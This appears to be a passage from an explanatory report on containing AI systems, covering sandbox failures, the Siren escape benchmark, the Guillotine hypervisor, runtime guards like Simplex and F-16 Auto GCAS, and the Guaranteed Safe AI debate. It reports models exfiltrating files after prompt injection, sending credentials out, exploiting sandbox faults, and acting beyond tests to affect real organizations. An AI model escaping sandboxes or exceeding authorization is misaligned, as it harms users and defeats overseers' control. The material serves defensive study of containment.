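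Data can leave a well-isolated sandbox through an allowed network connection. Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers, so a small program called a proxy allowed connections to their address. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic wrote. The proxy now passes only requests that carry the virtual machine's own key.

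Stolen credentials can also defeat a sandbox, because anyone who holds them can act from outside it. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. One step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the legitimate user, so a filter had nothing unusual to detect. Blocking the connection or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have prevented the theft regardless of the prompt. Cowork keeps credentials in the host's password store for this reason.

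Tools also act outside the sandbox. Anthropic moved some of Cowork's tools out of the virtual machine, partly because they had to work with databases and other programs on the host. If a tool runs on someone else's server, the owner can change what the tool does after the user has approved it.

People can also carry information out of a sandbox. If an agent recommends a payment and an employee makes it, no system call crosses the boundary. Anthropic originally had users approve each of Claude Code's risky actions, but they approved about 93% of the requests and became less attentive as the requests multiplied. Adding the process sandbox cut these requests by 84%. An optional classifier can now approve actions in the user's place, though it blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of the actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

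Tighter isolation has its own drawbacks. Companies' security software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so administrators have to collect its logs afterwards. And when the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, any failure during start-up left the user with nothing that could respond. Anthropic moved the part that talks to the user back to the host and left only code execution inside.

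### Faulty isolation and wrong settings

A sandbox can fail because of a fault in its isolation code. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that an external tester saw the related model Mythos 5.1 use a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

A sandbox can also fail because someone configured it wrongly, even if its isolation code is sound. This caused Claude's four break-ins during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic says the same outside partner had built all four tests, so the misconfigurations are closer to one repeated mistake than to four independent ones. No proof about a hypervisor would have helped, because a correct hypervisor delivers traffic to whatever network its operator has connected.

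In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on when it gave Mythos 5 a simulated network to attack, as was its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

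| What went wrong | Example | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation code had a fault | Files read by Mythos 5.1 | Repair, proof or a narrower interface |
| Settings differed from the plan | "Offline" tests with internet access | Trying to connect from inside before each run |
| A permitted route allowed too much | Cowork uploads, the institute's test | A narrower permission |

A simpler sandbox helps mainly with the first row. Anthropic found that the standard hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor held up in its products, while the parts it wrote itself failed. Cowork's proxy was presumably far smaller than the hypervisor. It checked the destination, as its designers had asked, so it would have passed a line-by-line review against that specification.

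Start-up is easy to overlook as well. Anthropic received three reports of faults that let a project's files run code in Claude Code before the user agreed to trust the folder. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of complete mediation already covered start-up.

### How models behave in weakened sandboxes

If a sandbox has a gap, the outcome depends on what the model does with it. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of this, which gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and leaves something outside that would help to finish it. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that the test has 26 weakened sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines, and more than 1,700 scenarios. A stronger outer sandbox protects real systems. The instructions may mention urgency, but they never tell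 or permit the model to leave the weakened sandbox.

Siren separately measures how often a model reaches outside the sandbox, uses what is there, and uses it without reasonable authorization. Mythos 5 engaged in unauthorized use in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. The rates for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models ranged from 0.6% to 1.6%, a range also given in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026).

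*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives higher figures from the model's launch. Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. These figures probably include uses that Siren's strictest measure would exclude, so the two sets aren't interchangeable. The rate fell by more than 90% on either measure.

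But the newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. So they have improved mostly in what they do after they find a gap. An operator who depends on that improvement is relying on the model's training, and a sandbox is supposed to make that reliance unnecessary. Anthropic doesn't fully know why the newer models do better.

Simple instructions that described the sandbox and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission cut attempts to reach outside by 68% to 96%. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting gaps and a check on each action before it ran. With all three measures, five models had no unauthorized uses, and Mythos 5 had them in 0.1% of scenarios.

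Even if 1,700 independent trials produced no failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.18%, and these scenarios aren't independent because they share 26 sandboxes. cheema's complaint about Anthropic's audits applies here too, since a model may behave better when it suspects a test. Anthropic cautions that the figures don't measure risk in real use and that the added measures don't replace fixing the sandbox.

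### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor for AI models that might try to break out. An ordinary hypervisor shares processor cores with its guests, which can leak information through timing. Guillotine would run the model and the hypervisor on separate cores. The model's cores would have no wires to the hypervisor's memory, so no software fault could let them read it directly.

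The model's only route to a disk, a network or a graphics processor would be a channel called a port. A request to read a file would take four steps:

1. The model's code writes the request into a small region of memory that both sides can use, and signals a hypervisor core.
2. The hypervisor core examines the request and decides whether it is reasonable.
3. If so, the hypervisor core reads the file and puts the data in the shared region.
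4. It signals the model's core that the data is ready.

A hypervisor core could also pause the model, inspect its memory, prevent it from creating new executable code and cut its power. The hypervisor wouldn't need to divide cores between guests or emulate their hardware, so its software could be simpler than usual. Mickens and colleagues want that software formally verified, as the seL4 kernel was.

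This simplicity depends on special chips, so the trusted computing base must include them, along with the code that operates the devices. If model cores can't use graphics processors directly, the software that controls those processors presumably has to run on the hypervisor's side, and graphics drivers are among the largest parts of a modern operating system. Graphics processors also do most of the computation when a large model runs, so inspecting every request to them could be slow.

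Guillotine has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its ports under normal monitoring |
| Probation | Administrators restrict the ports or record more |
| Severed | All ports close, but the model's cores stay on for inspection |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches physically disconnect the cables |
| Decapitation | The system damages the cables, so staff have to replace them |
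| Immolation | Fire, flooding or similar means destroy the hardware |

Seven administrators control the model's confinement level. At least five must agree to loosen it, and at least three to tighten it. A manipulative model would therefore need to persuade five people, either to loosen its confinement or to stop the others from tightening it. The hypervisor can tighten the level by itself but never loosen it. If the hypervisor and the control console lose contact, the system goes offline, much like a shutdown handler that ends the agent unless a fresh RUN arrives.

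These rules reduce failures of omission but allow more failures of commission. A broken cable could stop a healthy model, which would be a nuisance. Under the same voting rule, three mistaken administrators could order a data center destroyed, and nobody could reverse that.

The design also needs a misbehavior detector, which Mickens and colleagues put in the trusted computing base but treat as a black box, sketching a few ways to build one. A model whose requests all looked reasonable would stay at the standard level, however good the isolation was. Mickens and colleagues also assume that laws would require dangerous models to run on such machines and that inspectors would check the hardware in person. They report no prototype, speed measurement or proof for Guillotine.

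### Proving the containment layer

Moon and Varshney do have a proof, but about a different component. A hypervisor handles low-level requests from any code. Their containment layer handles actions from a fixed list, such as reading a file or calling a tool. They write the safety policy as a condition on each step:

Π(s, a, e, s′)

Here s is the layer's state, a is the action the AI asks for, e is the event the layer produces, and s′ is the new state. The condition must hold for every action the AI can pick from the list.

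PocketFlow's policy lets the AI read only inside a chosen folder, call only approved tools, and take no more than a set number of steps. Suppose the folder is `/work`. If the AI tries to read `/work/report.csv`, the layer produces a read event, which the policy allows. If it tries to read `/home/keys`, the layer produces an event with no effect, which the policy also allows. Since no single action can break the policy from any state the layer can reach, no sequence of actions can either, however cleverly the AI plans it.

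The proof uses refinement, as the seL4 proof did, but it matches events as well as states. Dafny then translates the verified layer into Python. Moon and Varshney tested the Python version on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

The guarantee depends heavily on the list of actions. If one approved tool runs any command the AI types, the policy still holds, but it places almost no limit on what the AI can do. The policy also concerns paths, so a link inside `/work` could lead outside that directory unless other code resolves the link first. The proof assumes that the AI can't bypass the layer, and an ordinary sandbox can help by blocking routes around it. That is one reason Moon and Varshney recommend using both.

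Language models wrote most of the specification and proof. The step that wrote the safety property normally couldn't see PocketFlow's code, so it couldn't just restate what the code did. The specification then had to pass three checks. It had to be valid Dafny, and the proof had to fail both when a program removed its main content and when a language model added a plausible mistake. Both test programs passed, and Dafny took at most 2.5 seconds for each path through them.

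Moon and Varshney also ran a version in which the language model could see the code. One program handled information that didn't fit their template for safety properties. The model left the relevant field empty, so a rule about everything in that field was true only because there was nothing in it. The specification passed all three checks and Dafny accepted the proof, even though the rule protected nothing. Moon and Varshney propose a fourth check that each rule applies to at least one thing that can happen.

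## Small guards around learned controllers

A sandbox is little use for a program that drives a car, because the program's job is to steer and brake. A guard for such a program has to let most commands through and take over only when a command is about to cause harm. Control engineers faced this problem long before neural networks. To them, a controller is anything that repeatedly reads the state of a machine and decides how to move it. Developers now train some controllers instead of writing them by hand, and nobody can verify a trained controller by reading it.

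### The Simplex design

In 2001 Lui Sha proposed pairing a complicated controller, which normally runs the machine, with a simple backup that engineers have verified. A small decision rule switches between them. Crenshaw (2008) describes this design, called the Simplex architecture, as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose programmers have proved that a bubble sort works. This is a slow method that repeatedly swaps neighboring items. They also have a much faster program that they can't verify, but they can still use it:

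1. The fast program sorts the list through a small verified component, which lets it move items but not change, add or delete them.
2. A checker reads through the result once to confirm that it is in order.
3. If the result is wrong or late, the bubble sort does the work instead.

For a million items, the check takes about a million comparisons and the bubble sort takes up to 500 billion. At a billion comparisons a second, a user whose fast program fails still gets the right answer in a little over eight minutes at most. Sha points out that the guarantee would hold even if a person did the fast sorting.

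Controllers are harder to check because nobody can tell in the middle of a turn whether a steering command is correct. Sha therefore uses a weaker test, which rejects a command only if it might put the machine in a state where the backup could no longer keep it stable. Poor commands that pass this test still go through. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses methods from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The 777 should stay within the conditions that the older methods can handle.

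In such a design, engineers have to verify that faults in the complicated controller cannot corrupt the backup or the switching software, that the backup runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the designers planned for. The 40-line shutdown handler failed the first two requirements because the agent could write to its files and take up all the processor time.

### A braking guard

A guard's timing matters as much as its backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the term runtime assurance for any mechanism that checks a controller's commands while the machine runs and changes the unsafe ones. It gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't yet broken the rule against collisions, but no controller can prevent the crash, so a guard has to act earlier, while the car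 can still stop.

Suppose a neural network drives a car at speed v toward a stationary obstacle. The backup controller brakes as hard as it can, slowing the car at a rate a, and the brakes take effect t seconds after the guard measures the distance. The car needs a distance of

d = vt + v² / 2a

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², the car needs 2 + 40 = 42 meters to stop. The guard makes one comparison and brakes if the obstacle is 42 meters away or less. An engineer could prove in half a page that the car always stops in time, whatever the network does.

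On a wet road, the same brakes might manage only 2.5 m/s². The guard still acts at 42 meters, and the car travels 2 meters before the brakes take effect. Over the remaining 40 meters, v² falls from 400 to 400 − 2 × 2.5 × 40 = 200, so the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. The code is correct, and the proof is still valid for a road that the car isn't on. Smaller errors also matter:

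| What differs from the designers' assumptions | Result when the guard brakes at 42 m |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The car stops just in time |
| The brakes take 0.2 seconds to act | It hits at 4.5 m/s |
| The sensor overstates the distance by 5 m | It hits at 7 m/s |
| The road is wet | It hits at 14 m/s |

The designers could assume the road is always wet, which raises the distance to 82 meters. But then a network that starts braking at 70 meters would set off the guard every time, even though 70 meters leaves plenty of room on a dry road. The designers could instead measure the road's grip and adjust the distance. This would reduce false alarms, but the grip sensor and the software that interprets it would become part of the trusted computing base.

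Hobbs and colleagues accept that a guarantee is invalid when the real machine differs significantly from the model. They present runtime assurance as extra protection for a controller that engineers already have some confidence in. Its great practical advantage is that developers can retrain the main controller every week without repeating the proof, because the proof doesn't depend on how that controller works.

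Some guards adjust each command slightly instead of switching controllers as Simplex does, which interferes less with the main controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares the alternatives and finds that these guards can make the controls chatter and need a lot of computation while the machine is running. Designs that blend two controllers are hard to verify. The comparison favors Simplex for machines with little computing power and tight time limits.

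### The F-16's ground-collision guard

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Then the jet rolled its wings level and pulled up by itself. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

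The guard was the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which has the same structure as the braking guard, with the pilot as the untrusted controller. According to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, the system finds the aircraft's position by GPS and looks up the surrounding terrain in a digital map. It also predicts the aircraft's path. According to Edwards AFB, where the Air Force tested the system, recovery starts the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until it is clear of the terrain.

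Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. Collisions with the ground had caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, announcing that Israel would install the system, said at least that many pilots and aircraft had been saved. The US Navy is about to fit it to two types of jet, according to Aviation Week (2026).

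Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, so it has an interest in the system's reputation. Its count covers only the saves, not any crashes of equipped aircraft or any unnecessary pull-ups. But the saves are real, and Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure. If those recoveries were typical of real ones, testers could be 99% confident that fewer than about one in 360 would fail.

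This is a clear success for a guard, but it is weak evidence for small ones. Lockheed Martin calls the algorithms complex, and the developers worked on the system for nearly three decades. The trusted computing base also includes GPS and the terrain map. The hazard, though, was simple. The ground doesn't move, surveyors have mapped it, and engineers know very well how an F-16 flies. Almost no pilot flies into the ground on purpose, so preventing a collision rarely conflicts with another goal.

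The late trigger keeps false alarms down, because a pilot who was going to pull up would normally have done so already. This might not work as well with AI pilots, such as the agents that can fly the aircraft described in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026). An AI pilot that trained with a similar guard could learn to fly very low and let the guard pull it up. The physics of the recovery would be the same, but the guard would have to intervene much more often.

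### Guaranteed Safe AI

Many of the harms people fear from AI are harder to describe than hitting the ground. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general approach that would cover some of them. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The result can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

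The braking guard already has all three parts. A chatbot that must never give harmful advice would need them too:

| Part | Braking guard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Speed, distance, delay and braking rate | Who reads the advice, what they do and what happens next |
| Safety specification | The distance to the obstacle stays above zero | Nobody comes to harm |
| Verifier | A program that checks a short proof | A program that checks a long proof |

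Only the verifier can stay small, since a short program can check even a very long proof. The world model and the specification grow with the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. A specification at level 3 covers a few limited properties that someone can write by hand, while one at level 7 would contain everything that people might want in any situation.

When Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024, one doubt was whether anyone could produce the proofs. They expected AI to do much of the proving, and AI systems have since written proofs for a lot of ordinary software. The dispute is now mostly about the world model and the specification.

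### Whether the difficulty has only moved

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular software testing tool, made the critics' main point that a developer with a proof still has to convince others that the world model matches the world. The problem remains, and "you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather developers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

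The specification can be hard to write. For example, a color picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels consists of about 3.1 million numbers, and a formal definition of "this picture contains a dog" would have to give an answer for every possible combination of them. Nobody knows how to write such a definition. Developers can train a neural network that recognizes dogs well, but if they use it as the definition, a proof can show only that the guard agrees with the network. If the network misclassifies a fox as a dog, a guard that makes the same mistake still passes the proof.

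Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes a similar case about the world model. Engineers used a formal verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The guarantee covered faults in the program, but not a defective transistor in the computer or the success of the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

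Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated much of this, and their best reply concerns the system as a whole. A designer can specify that a car must not hit anything without formally defining a dog. The specification can refer to the distance between the car and the nearest object, even if the car detects objects with a neural network and nobody can say formally what that network should recognize. This is a good answer for the specification, but it doesn't help the car detect the dog, and a guard can't act on a distance it never receives.

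They also answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose it has at most one chance in a million of being wrong at each step, and a car's controller takes ten steps a second. An hour has 36,000 steps, so a proven property would hold for the whole hour with a probability of at least

(1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁶'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 96.5%

That would still allow a failure about every 28 hours. To guarantee no more than one failure in a million hours, the chance of an error at each step would have to be below about one in 36 billion. The formula is sound, but the proof doesn't provide the error rate, which someone has to estimate from data or judgment. Test driving couldn't establish a rate as low as one in 36 billion.

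A third reply is that any plan for safe AI depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true and useful, since someone who reads "braking rate: 5 m/s²" can ask whether it holds in rain. The same assumption would be almost impossible to find inside a trained network. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and a model of how millions of people react to advice might be too large for anyone to review.

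Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, the world must be predictable enough to model accurately. This is less convincing, because an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every action the AI might take.

The two sides have also debated different claims about machines that make DNA. Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson criticize the idea of proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless to people. Dickson points out that in 2022 leading researchers could simulate a minimal cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed something much narrower, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

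Both are right about the version they discuss. A guard can compare an order with a list of dangerous sequences, and a proof can show that it never lets a listed one through. But the guard would miss dangerous sequences that nobody has listed, just as a word list in an output filter misses unlisted words. A list of permitted sequences would be safer, but it would block legitimate research on new ones.

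The critics' case is strongest for chatbots and other systems whose effects depend on what people do with the output. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" is vague and that a chatbot's specification would need a very detailed world model. A simpler proxy for harm could work in ordinary use but fail when a capable AI optimizes against it. The defenders have their strongest case for machines with a few measurable quantities and well-understood physics. Engineers already prove that some robots and aircraft controllers stay within safe limits. Several of the plan's other examples, such as a login that provably requires the right password, need no theory of human behavior.

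### Guards that need AI to see

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) reach a different conclusion from the same difficulties. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, they distinguish "safe AI", where developers try to make the model itself trustworthy, from "safe use of AI", where engineers put checks around a model they don't trust. They favor the second and consider it intractable to align opaque models with human goals. They also call Guaranteed Safe AI speculative in their longer report.

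Their approach works best when ordinary software can check the AI's answer. If a company uses AI to plan delivery routes, for example, a short program can confirm that every parcel is on exactly one van and that no van is overloaded. If the check fails, an older planning program can take over. This is the same as Sha's sorting design, and it requires no theory of how the AI works. Because the system has a definite purpose, engineers can also list the possible harms and decide how rare each one has to be.

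A self-driving car is harder to guard because the braking rule needs the distance to the nearest obstacle, which must come from cameras and other sensors. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that perception is difficult to provide without AI, so the guard may itself contain a neural network. The one-line comparison is then the smallest part of the guard, and a proof of it assumes that the network detected the obstacle.

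One proposal is to build guards in layers. The first guard might use AI to perceive the road, a simpler or different system would guard that one, and the last layer would be conventional engineering. For a car, the last layer could be a plain distance sensor connected to the brakes. But such a sensor can't distinguish a plastic bag from a rock, so it will either stop the car for bags or, if made less sensitive, miss some rocks. It can protect against a gross failure of the other layers, but it can't replace them.

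Bloomfield and Rushby also want a guard's AI to differ from the AI it checks, but the difference helps only if the two rarely fail together. Dalrymple and colleagues would multiply the failure rates of a car's cameras, radar and laser sensors if the sensors failed independently. But a snowstorm could easily affect all three, and two networks trained on the same pictures may have trouble detecting the same pedestrians. Such a guard also gets almost no credit under Littlewood and Rushby's bound, because a neural network is nearly certain to have at least one fault. An assessor would have to measure how often the detectors fail together, on roads and in weather like those the car will face.

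General-purpose assistants that write software, answer letters and do research are the hardest to guard. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that people often can't specify a correct result for these tasks and can only recognize one when they see it. An answer can also be dangerous because it is correct, as when someone asks how to make a weapon. The guard is then likely to be another AI model, like the learned classifiers in today's output filters. Bloomfield and Rushby want such checkers to be demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor, but don't explain how to demonstrate this when people can't specify a correct answer.

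Their case for external checks doesn't depend on solving that problem. Even an imperfect filter can stop some harm, and an operator can add one without waiting for a theory of how the model works. But Bloomfield and Rushby wrote mainly about systems only a little more capable than those of 2025. A more capable system might search for inputs that its guard misjudges. It would find few in a one-line braking rule, but a guard that uses a neural network to see the road might misjudge any of millions of possible images.
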